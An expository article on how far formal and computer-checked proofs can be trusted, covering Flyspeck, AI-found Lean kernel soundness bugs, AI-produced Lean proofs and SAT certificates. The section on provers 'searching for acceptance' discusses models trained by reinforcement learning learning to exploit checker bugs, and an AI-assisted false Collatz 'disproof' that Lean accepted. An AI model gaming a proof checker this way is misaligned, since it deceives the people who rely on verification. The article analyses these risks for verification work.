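With 32 pieces, the calculation proves the inequality for all of the infinitely many values of x. The failure with 16 pieces suggests only that the bounds are too loose, not that the inequality is false. Only three of the 16 pieces fail, those starting at 7/16, 8/16 and 9/16. A program can halve only these three, giving 19 pieces in total.

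The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. Cutting the range of each of six variables into 32 pieces would produce about a billion boxes. Hales and Ferguson therefore used better bounds, based on how steep a function is in the middle of a piece and how fast its steepness can change. In the example, such a bound needs only three pieces, which would make 729 boxes for six variables.

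Inequalities that only just hold are still slow to prove. Showing that $x - x^2$ stays below 0.251 with the simple bound would require dividing the interval into more than 1,000 equal pieces. Hales reports that most of the computing time for the Kepler conjecture went into small boxes where the two sides of an inequality were nearly equal.

### The Flyspeck project

Hales was frustrated with the refereeing and decided to bypass it. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. The name contains the letters F, P and K in that order, for "formal proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work, and Hales, Solovyev and Hoang (2014) announced on August 10, 2014, that the project was complete. It had taken about 20 work-years, and the proof scripts came to about half a million lines.

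| Part of the proof | Size | Proof assistant | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 300 pages | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | 18,762 graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 cases | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | nearly 1,000, split into more than 23,000 | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

Checking the inequalities took so long because the formal proof never relies on the processor's own arithmetic with decimals. HOL Light derives the result of every addition and multiplication as a theorem. Hales's ordinary program could check the same inequalities in about 10 hours, so the formal check took roughly 500 times as long.

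Flyspeck proved the Kepler conjecture, which is what most people cared about, but it did not show that the 1998 proof was correct. While his collaborators were formalizing the argument, Hales rewrote it to use a simpler way of dividing space that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007. The list of inequalities is also completely different. Hales and colleagues therefore say that they cannot vouch for the original text or its programs.

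The work corrected hundreds of small errors. It also uncovered a bug in the original program for listing tame graphs, in the part that uses symmetry to save time. The 1998 calculation happened not to trigger the bug, so its list was complete, but the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs. Such an omission is serious because a missing graph could belong to a counterexample that nobody ever examines.

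According to Hales, at least three groups have run all of the checks: the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. A second run of the inequalities at Radboud University in October 2014 took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. These runs used the same scripts, so they mainly protect against faulty machines and interrupted calculations.

Mark Adams exported the main part of the proof, step by step, to HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed with particular attention to trustworthiness, and HOL Zero accepted it. This check would probably have exposed an error that was only in HOL Light. But the exported part assumes the results of the three large computations, so HOL Zero has not confirmed those.

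### A statement short enough to read

Nobody can survey half a million lines of proof scripts, but a reader can survey the statement that they prove. A set V of points in space is a packing if any two different points of V are at least 2 apart. The points are the centers of balls of radius 1. In words, the formal statement is this:

*For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every* $r \geq 1$, *V has at most* $\pi r^3/\sqrt{18} + c r^2$ *points inside a sphere of radius r around the origin.*

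Dividing the number of points by $r^3$ shows that this is Kepler's claim. A ball of radius 1 has volume $4\pi/3$ and the container has volume $4\pi r^3/3$, so $N$ balls fill a fraction $N/r^3$ of the container. The statement therefore implies that the density is at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$. The $c/r$ term allows for balls that stick out of the container, and it shrinks toward zero as the container grows.

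The details of the statement matter, as they did in Gonthier's definitions. Without the condition that r is at least 1, the statement would be false, because a sphere around a single center contains one point however small its volume is. An error in the order of the words would have been more dangerous, because it could have made the statement trivial. If the statement had said that for every packing and every r there is a number c, anyone could have chosen a huge c for each r, and HOL Light would have accepted a proof of a few lines that did not establish the Kepler conjecture.

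The reader also has to know that the symbols mean what they appear to mean. To help, Hales and colleagues print a theorem of about half a page that fixes the meaning of the terms in the statement, including square roots, distance and counting. For π, the theorem gives the series $1 - 1/3 + 1/5 - \dots$, which adds up to π/4, and bounds the error after each term, so a formal definition that accidentally described another number would not fit.

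A short statement makes a formal proof useful to people who can't read the proof itself. If the statement of the Kepler conjecture had needed 10,000 lines of definitions, the proof might have been just as correct, but readers would have had no good way to tell what it proved. Adams, who described how to audit Flyspeck, adds that an auditor should run the scripts, look for unapproved axioms and assume that the authors might be cheating. Most of this requires someone trained in using the proof assistants rather than an expert on sphere packing.

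### The statement that people translated by hand

In his retrospective, Hales calls the list of tame graphs the "weakest link" in Flyspeck. It is the only part that his collaborators proved in Isabelle. They translated only the statement into HOL Light, by hand, and the rest of the project uses it as an assumption. Neither proof assistant has checked that the two versions of the statement are equivalent.

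A mismatch between the HOL Light and Isabelle definitions of a tame graph could undermine the proof only if the HOL Light definition were looser. HOL Light has checked that every counterexample would have a graph that is tame by its own definition. If that definition were accidentally stricter than Isabelle's, the Isabelle list would still cover every such graph. A looser definition might admit graphs that the Isabelle search never covered, and one of them could belong to a counterexample.

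The risk is probably small because the translation involved no mathematical reasoning, both systems generate their lists of graphs from the same file, and a person can compare the definitions line by line. But the two sides had to be kept consistent as the project changed. In *Flyspeck I*, the online record of the Isabelle part, Bauer and Nipkow (2006) list a change to the numbers in the definition of tameness in July 2014, a month before the project ended. They also state that their numbers are identical to those in the rest of Flyspeck.

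Hales has other regrets. The Isabelle part defines a planar graph as any graph that a certain algorithm can draw, and he designed that algorithm around 1993 without formal proof in mind. Connecting this definition to the one in HOL Light was possible but, he writes, very unpleasant. The nonlinear inequalities were also checked in many separate sessions, and a specially modified version of HOL Light combined the results, so an auditor has to check that modification too.

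Nobody seems to have removed this weak link yet. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk, John Harrison and Alexey Solovyev took steps toward proving the list of tame graphs inside HOL Light. Solovyev's experiments suggested that the calculation would take about 3,000 hours, but the work remained unpublished, and in 2022 Hales still described the merger as in progress. As of February 2026, a repository of the Flyspeck project still kept the Isabelle files only as an aid to translating the statement. Redoing the whole proof in another proof assistant would also solve the problem, but nobody seems to have done that either. Kim Morrison has put the conjecture on a list of challenges for Lean, and its entry, *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, was still marked "Not yet solved" in June 2026.

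### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

The formal proofs of two related theorems are not split between proof assistants. Mathematicians can define balls and density in any number of dimensions, and in 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest packing in eight dimensions is one called $E_8$, with a density of $\pi^4/384$, or about 0.25. She and several collaborators soon proved a similar result in 24 dimensions.

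These proofs are much shorter than Hales's. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed in 2003 that any function with certain properties gives an upper bound on the density of sphere packings, and Viazovska found a function whose bound equals the density of the $E_8$ packing. No comparable function is available in three dimensions, so her method doesn't provide an easier proof of the Kepler conjecture.

Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska began to formalize the eight-dimensional proof in Lean in March 2024. By early 2026 the project had about 20,000 lines, including the definitions and the statement of the theorem. Then Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., completed the proof in five days and brought the total to 80,000 lines, later cut to 60,000. The 24-dimensional proof took two more weeks and more than 200,000 lines, according to AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized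 with AI* (2026). Flyspeck had taken 20 work-years, but its proof was much harder to formalize, and Gauss had a detailed human plan to follow.

The formal proofs added little assurance, because no one had seriously doubted Viazovska's results. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, 2026) had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use. Gauss was less help with those goals. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and it also proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. The team is still investigating how closely Gauss's proof follows the one they had planned. But they can be confident about what Gauss proved, because people wrote the definitions and the statement of the theorem before it started.

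A much larger case followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, and a person reading one line every second would need more than six months to finish it. Yet a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends on nothing else, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. It is therefore very unlikely that he proved the wrong theorem. Several proof checkers had also accepted the proof, though a day is not much time to find a fault in the checkers.

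## What the verdict of a proof checker depends on

Nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean, so people who believe the Riemann proof are trusting the programs that accepted it. A proof checker can wrongly accept a proof if its logic is inconsistent, if somebody has added an extra axiom unnoticed, or if the kernel, the compiler or the processor has a fault. Even without these problems, the checker confirms only the statement that people typed in, with the definitions they gave it. These worries used to be fairly theoretical, because the people who wrote formal proofs were not trying to get false ones accepted. In 2026, AI systems began to find faults in checkers, and AI companies published formal proofs alongside written ones that hardly anyone could follow.

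### The logic and its axioms

A proof checker based on an inconsistent logic would be useless no matter how well it was programmed, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory, a kind of logic in which a proof is an expression and the theorem it proves is the expression's type. Rocq and Lean use descendants of this logic. Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that the 1971 version was inconsistent, and Martin-Löf had to weaken it.

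Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the best anyone can do is show that it is consistent if another logic is. In 2019, Mario Carneiro proved that the logic of an earlier version of Lean is consistent if set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt.

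Extra axioms are a more practical problem. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review by the company noze, also looks for the word "sorry", which marks a gap in a proof, and for the command native_decide. This command accepts the output of a compiled program without making the kernel derive it, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel.

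### Letting only the kernel make theorems

Most of the code in a proof assistant is outside the kernel. This code searches for proofs, interprets notation and does routine algebra, and it surely has bugs. In the 1970s, Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh found a way to keep such bugs from producing false theorems. The method is named after their system, LCF (Logic for Computable Functions).

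In an LCF-style system, theorems are a type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. Each function carries out one rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", or an error if it gets anything else. Anyone can write a program that calls these functions a million times. If the program has a bug, it may fail to find a proof, but it can't create a false theorem as long as the kernel is correct and the programming language blocks every other way of creating theorems.

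HOL Light, the proof assistant behind most of Flyspeck, has a kernel with ten rules of inference, three axioms and only about 400 lines of code. The kernel is short enough for a person to check in full, unlike the half-million lines of Flyspeck that it verified.

An LCF-style system does not have to keep its proofs. To save memory, Milner let the system discard each step once the kernel had checked it. A later skeptic therefore has no finished proof to inspect and has to run everything again. Nicolaas de Bruijn's system Automath, which he began in the 1960s, kept the whole proof. Henk Barendregt later named the de Bruijn criterion after him. A proof assistant meets this criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small independent program can check. A skeptic can write that program from scratch, without trusting any of the original code.

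Lean and Rocq both keep complete proofs, so a separate program can check them. Chris Bailey wrote one for Lean, called nanoda, in a different programming language. But a checker for Lean can't be as small as HOL Light's kernel, because Lean's logic has more complicated rules. Many of them concern inductive definitions, which list the ways of building an object. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some inductive definitions would lead to contradictions, and the kernel has to reject them.

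### Proving that a checker is correct

Even an expert can overlook a mistake in 400 lines, and reading the kernel doesn't reveal faults in the compiler that turns it into machine code. So several teams have tried to prove formally that a checker is correct.

The most complete result is Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022. Candle is a version of HOL Light with a formal proof that covers its machine code. The proof shows that every theorem Candle produces is valid in its logic, so readers no longer need to trust the kernel's programmers or the compiler. They still have to trust the processor and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the proof about Candle. But a bug in HOL4 would matter only if it hid a bug in Candle.

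Rocq's logic is harder to deal with. In 2020, when Rocq was still called Coq, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. In their MetaCoq project, they wrote down the rules of Coq's logic and proved that a new checker follows them. Because of Gödel's theorem, they had to assume one important property of the logic rather than prove it. Their checker also left out some features of Coq's own checker, such as modules for organizing large proofs.

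Carneiro is attempting something similar for Lean with Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean. It can already check all of Mathlib, but the proof that it is correct is unfinished. One of the last missing parts concerns a complicated kind of inductive definition, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post by two specialists in formal proof. In July 2026, a bug turned up in the part of Lean's official kernel that handles these definitions.

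### The bugs of 2026

People found two soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel in July 2026, both with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) announced it on July 22. It allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The user first writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. Comparator then runs the untrusted proof in isolation, exports the result as plain data and checks that it proves that statement.

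The second bug did affect Comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's authors, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. It says that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it.

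*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, published on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the kernel left out a check when it processed one complicated kind of inductive definition. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day, but the false proof had already been public for three days.

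More surprisingly, the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel left out, but it had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had fixed only a week before the report about Lean. The old version accepted the part of the proof that the official kernel ignored. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over that part of its design.

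Independent checking did help here, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. The organization that develops Lean announced the fix and urged anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update both checkers. It also promised more testing and more independent checkers. People can rerun old proofs through the corrected kernel, so a bug does little lasting harm once found.

### When the prover is searching for acceptance

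Mathematicians had used Lean for years without running into the July bugs, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because an honest mistake is usually a step that does not follow, which the kernel rejects. To trigger the second bug by accident, someone would have had to write a rare kind of invalid definition and also bypass the part of Lean that normally catches such errors. Checking Mathlib does not test for this either, since its proofs are supposed to be valid.

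Bugs in a proof checker matter much more when the prover searches for anything the checker will accept. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their bugs are unrelated. An honest mistake would then get past both about once in a million. But a program that can try millions of variations and keep whatever passes has a good chance of finding a faulty proof that both accept. A second checker still helps, because it leaves fewer such proofs to find, but the one-in-a-million figure no longer describes the risk.

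AI companies have a reason to build such provers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Lean can supply the reward automatically by accepting or rejecting each proof. But a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel earns the same reward as a valid one, so training could teach the model to look for bugs.

Max and Thomas, the two specialists in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether unnoticed flaws in Lean proofs will cause serious trouble. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, but whose flaw is discovered only after 48 hours or more. The flaw could come from a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

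Max argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He adds that this may already have happened. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and it is unclear whether people found all of them by looking or a model exposed some by cheating in training.

Thomas, who works on Lean for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks people would notice. The exported proof is inert data, so experts can examine it safely and in many ways. Tricks that get past the kernel tend to fail elsewhere. For example, if someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it. People who reviewed the disproof could tell that it was cheating, and so could Claude.

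The Collatz example is somewhat weak evidence for Thomas's side. Kumar published it openly, partly to promote a company that uses Candle, and its startling conclusion made people suspicious. A faulty proof of something that nearly everyone already believes would raise less suspicion. It might also be hidden in millions of lines of code, which Thomas agrees is a worry. The Lean and Mathlib communities spent one day on the Riemann proof, half the time that the bet gives experts to find a flaw. They used several checkers, which makes a shared bug unlikely, but the proof came from a kind of prover that the checkers' developers have only recently begun to plan for.

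### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A safer kernel doesn't help if the statement is wrong. Members of the Lean community therefore favor "challenge files", which set the statement before anyone submits a proof, so an author can't quietly change the theorem or add an axiom. Somebody still has to check that the challenge file states the right problem, just as somebody had to compare Flyspeck's two versions of the list of tame graphs.

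Formal proofs about software have the same limit. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. Its proofs about these two operations are correct, but nobody had set out to prove anything about the part that reads an archive's directory. If a 156-byte file lists its contents as several exabytes of data, lean-zip runs out of memory and crashes.

### What OpenAI's Lean theorem has to say

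The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had proved that smooth flows can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to produce and verify a Lean version. OpenAI released a 166-page written proof and the Lean code.

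This release involves three separate claims: that Lean has proved a certain theorem, that this theorem answers the prize problem, and that the written argument is correct. The first is the easiest to check because anyone can run the code. Lean's developers had fixed both July bugs by then, so running it with current versions of the kernel and nanoda would guard against them. Nobody seems to have reported a fault in the Lean proof itself.

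Whether the theorem answers the prize problem depends on its exact wording. In the equations

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f an outside force. The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, lists four statements and offers the prize for a proof of any of them. Statements A and B say that smooth flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. Statements C and D say that they can break down, and allow a force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. It treats the use of a force as the weak point of the claim, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that the official problem allows one.

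However, the force must be smooth at all times. Without this condition the problem would be trivial. Take any smooth swirling motion v(x) that dies out far away and satisfies the second equation, and let the fluid's velocity at time t be

$$u(x,t) = \frac{t}{1-t}\,v(x).$$

The fluid starts at rest and becomes infinitely fast at time 1. Setting p to zero and solving the first equation for f gives the force that produces this motion. The force also becomes infinite at time 1, so the example shows only that an infinitely strong force can make a fluid move infinitely fast. If the Lean statement had left out the condition on the force, Lean would have accepted a proof based on this example.

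The official statement also requires that no smooth solution of finite energy exist for the given initial condition and force. Finding one solution that breaks down doesn't rule out another that stays smooth, so the written proof includes a lemma showing that two solutions must agree. A Lean theorem stating only that some solution breaks down would be weaker than the official statement.

Comparing these conditions with the Lean code takes far less work than reading the proof, which is partly why experts could certify the Riemann proof within a day. OpenAI asked five physicists to check that the Lean code for another of its proofs, about Yang–Mills theory, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they were satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. No comparable certificate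 for the Navier–Stokes statement seems to be public, although the Clay Institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled".

### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean has not checked the written argument in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalization of the paper's results, which readers could easily take to mean that Lean had checked the argument as well.

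They begin with the school-level theorem that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that neither factor is ever negative. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but this product equals −1. When they asked for a Lean version of the argument, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so Lean accepted a valid proof of the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

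This can happen whenever the only test of a translation is whether Lean accepts it. The model uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. If it comes across a gap in the proof, it can fill it or choose another route. A more capable model is better at this, so its success is weaker evidence about the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then compare two passages of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. The first passage solves an equation by breaking a function into waves. Each wave has a frequency k, a pair of whole numbers, and the solution divides the size of each wave by a number that can be as small as roughly 1/|k|. This can make high-frequency waves larger by a factor of about |k|. The function has to be smooth to compensate, and each additional derivative that the proof controls makes the waves smaller by a factor of |k|.

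The written proof uses four additional derivatives, so the terms shrink like $|k|^{-4}\cdot|k| = |k|^{-3}$. The number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero grows in proportion to r. The terms therefore add up roughly like

$$\sum_r r\cdot r^{-3} = \sum_r \frac{1}{r^2},$$

which is finite. The Lean proof uses five additional derivatives, so it establishes a weaker result than the paper states.

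This mismatch doesn't indicate an error, because the calculation above supports the paper's version. Four is the smallest number that works, since three would give the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger result elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it.

The second mismatch is more substantial. In the proof that two solutions must agree, both versions need an upper bound on a term involving the pressure, but the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. The written proof also cites a theorem from the literature here, which the Lean proof doesn't use, so the Lean check can't show whether the paper applied that theorem correctly.

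Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has proved the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They ask that the written proof go through the same peer review as any other. They used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches and then worked through the two passages by hand, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in every mathematical text, a problem they rank as harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But that result covers all possible texts, so it does not rule out carefully comparing one 166-page paper with its code.

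OpenAI's only reply seems to be a brief one in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The company says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatches, but the company thereby concedes the main point, because Lean would then have checked only one of the two. Anders Hansen, one of the paper's authors, told the newspaper that he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. Flyspeck similarly left the 1998 text on the Kepler conjecture unchecked, but Hales and his colleagues said so themselves.

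The written proof matters mainly because people hope to learn from it, but so far they have learned little. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the proof "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could be useful after serious rewriting (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Mathematicians who spoke to NPR in September believed it was technically correct.

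In early December, people had still not verified the solution as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to a BBC News report summarized in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. The Clay Institute has called its review "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians before it can receive the prize. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

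## Certificates for computations too large to read

Mathematicians can at least try to read a written version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The 200-terabyte proof about the number 7,825 has no such version, because it came from a search for a coloring that found none. That result is hard to trust on its own, and the program has to produce a certificate, because a program that skipped half the colorings would also have found nothing.

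### Writing a search as a formula

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, turned the coloring problem into a Boolean formula, which is a formula whose variables can only be true or false. The variable $x_i$ is true if the number i is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

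$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5), \qquad (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5).$$

The left condition requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the right one requires at least one to be blue. Conditions of this form are called clauses. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 Pythagorean triples, and each triple gives two clauses, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. A coloring exists exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Programs that look for such a choice are called SAT solvers, where "SAT" is short for "satisfiability".

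If the answer is yes, an example is enough to prove it. Heule and his coauthors found a coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second, however it was found. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives a newer example, which divides the numbers from 1 to 207 into five lists so that no list contains two different numbers and their sum. Checking it means going through 10,609 sums. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) mentions a conjecture from the 1950s that five such lists could not go past 196, which the new example refutes.

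If the answer is no, there is no example to show. The solver has to prove that every choice fails, in steps simple enough for a small program to check.

### A complete certificate for four clauses

Take these four clauses:

1. a ∨ b
2. a ∨ ¬b
3. ¬a ∨ c
4. ¬a ∨ ¬c

No choice of true and false for a, b and c satisfies all of them. Here is a complete certificate of that fact:

| Number | New clause | Clauses to use |
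|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | 1, 2 |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 |

The checker tests each new clause by assuming it is false and following the consequences. It finds these consequences by unit propagation, which means looking for a clause in which every part but one is false, so the remaining part must be true.

To test clause 5, the checker sets a to false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes both parts of clause 2 false. So a must be true in any solution, and the checker adds "a" to the list.

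Clause 6 is the empty clause. It has no parts, so it can't be true, and deriving it means deriving a contradiction. Clause 5 requires a to be true, and clause 3 then requires c to be true, but these values make both parts of clause 4 false. The four clauses therefore have no solution.

With three variables, trying all eight combinations would have been just as easy. But each additional variable doubles the number of combinations, while a single line of a certificate can rule out a huge number of them.

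The check does not rely on the solver being correct. Suppose a faulty solver reported that clauses 1 to 3 have no solution and produced the same certificate without the reference to clause 4. The checker would accept "a" as before. It would then derive that a and c are true, but no clause would fail, so it would reject the last line. Making a and c true in fact satisfies all three clauses. A bug in the solver can produce a certificate that fails, but a correct checker will reject any certificate for a formula that has a solution.

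Real certificates may also contain steps that do not follow from the clauses but are still harmless. In the Pythagorean problem, swapping red and blue throughout a valid coloring gives another valid coloring. The solver can therefore assume that the number 2,520 is red, which halves the work. Heule and his coauthors picked this number because it appears in the most triples. The format they used, DRAT, has a rule for justifying such assumptions, so the checker can test them too.

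### Pythagorean triples and Schur number five

The Pythagorean formula was too hard to solve in one piece, so a program split it into a million cases, each fixing the colors of some numbers. A solver refuted each case separately. A further certificate showed that the cases covered every possibility, so there could be no valid coloring in a case the solver had not checked.

The certificates came to almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked them all but could not share files of that size, so they published 68 gigabytes of data describing how they had split the problem. Anyone with this data could regenerate the certificates in about 13,000 processor-hours. But Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, reports that the link to the data was dead in August 2026. Skeptics who can't get a copy elsewhere have to repeat the splitting too, which originally took another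 21,900 hours.

The search also gave a partial explanation of why the coloring fails at 7,825. Once 2,520 is red, every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red and makes 625 and 7,800 blue. But

$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2,$$

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. A person can check this equation with a pocket calculator. That those four numbers always get these colors is itself a result of the computation, though, so the explanation only goes one step back.

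Schur number five is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be colored with five colors so that no a, b and c of the same color satisfy a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. The two-color problem is easy to solve by hand. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5, so the answer is 4.

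The Schur number for five colors is 160. This is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be colored with five colors so that no solution of a + b = c has all its numbers in one color. There are 2,447,113,088 such colorings of the numbers up to 160, and none can be extended to 161. Heule proved this by splitting the problem into about 10 million cases, and the certificates took up more than two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) even after compression.

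The checker for Schur number five came with a formal proof of correctness, written in the theorem prover ACL2. The original checker for the Pythagorean triples had no such proof, but *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second run with a formally verified checker. That run took 2,608 processor-days and confirmed the result, "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct".

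### Whether the formula matches the problem

That proviso matters because a certificate applies only to the formula. Translating the problem into the formula is called encoding, and if the encoding is wrong, a valid certificate may not settle the original problem. If the program that wrote the Pythagorean formula had also treated 3, 4 and 6 as a triple, it would have ruled out some valid colorings. The formula might then have had no solution even though a coloring existed, and every checker would have accepted the certificate.

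Leaving out a triple would not have invalidated a "no" answer, since dropping a condition can only add solutions, as in the linear programs for the Kepler conjecture. So anyone checking the encoding of a negative result mainly has to make sure that every clause follows from the problem.

*The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things people must believe before accepting such a proof: that the encoding is correct, that the program implements it correctly, and that the checker is correct. It adds that nobody can formally guarantee that the encoding is correct. That is too pessimistic if the problem already has a formal statement, because one can then prove that the encoding is faithful to it. As with any formal proof, people must still judge whether the statement matches what they meant.

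The program that writes the formula for the Pythagorean triples problem has only 19 lines of C, so a person can check it by reading it. Luís Cruz-Filipe and his coauthors later verified the encoding in Coq. For Schur number five, Heule left the encoding unverified because it takes only about a dozen lines of code. This seems reasonable, since both formulas are nearly word-for-word translations of their problems.

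The empty hexagon number is harder to encode. Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher showed in 2024 that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other points inside. For 29 points this can fail. There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, so a solver can't work with their positions directly. Instead, the formula uses a variable for each of the 4,060 sets of three points to record whether the path through them turns left or right. These turns determine which hexagons are convex and empty.

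Heule and Scheucher had only sketched the argument that connects the geometry to the formula, and they had used several shortcuts to make the formula smaller. In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) proved this connection in Lean, which took about 300 hours of work and 4,700 lines. They found a small error in a step that rearranges the points, where Heule and Scheucher had assumed that x/y increases from point to point, when only y/x does. They also found a typo in one of the conditions, though the condition was correct in the code. The theorem still held, but these errors show that the encoding needed checking more than the solver did.

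Subercaseaux and colleagues then solved the formula again. A formally verified checker called cake_lpr tested each certificate while the solver was still writing it, so they never had to store the certificates. Lean took the checker's result as an axiom instead of checking the certificates itself, so readers have to trust that cake_lpr checked the same formula that Lean had produced.

### A theorem from 26 terabytes

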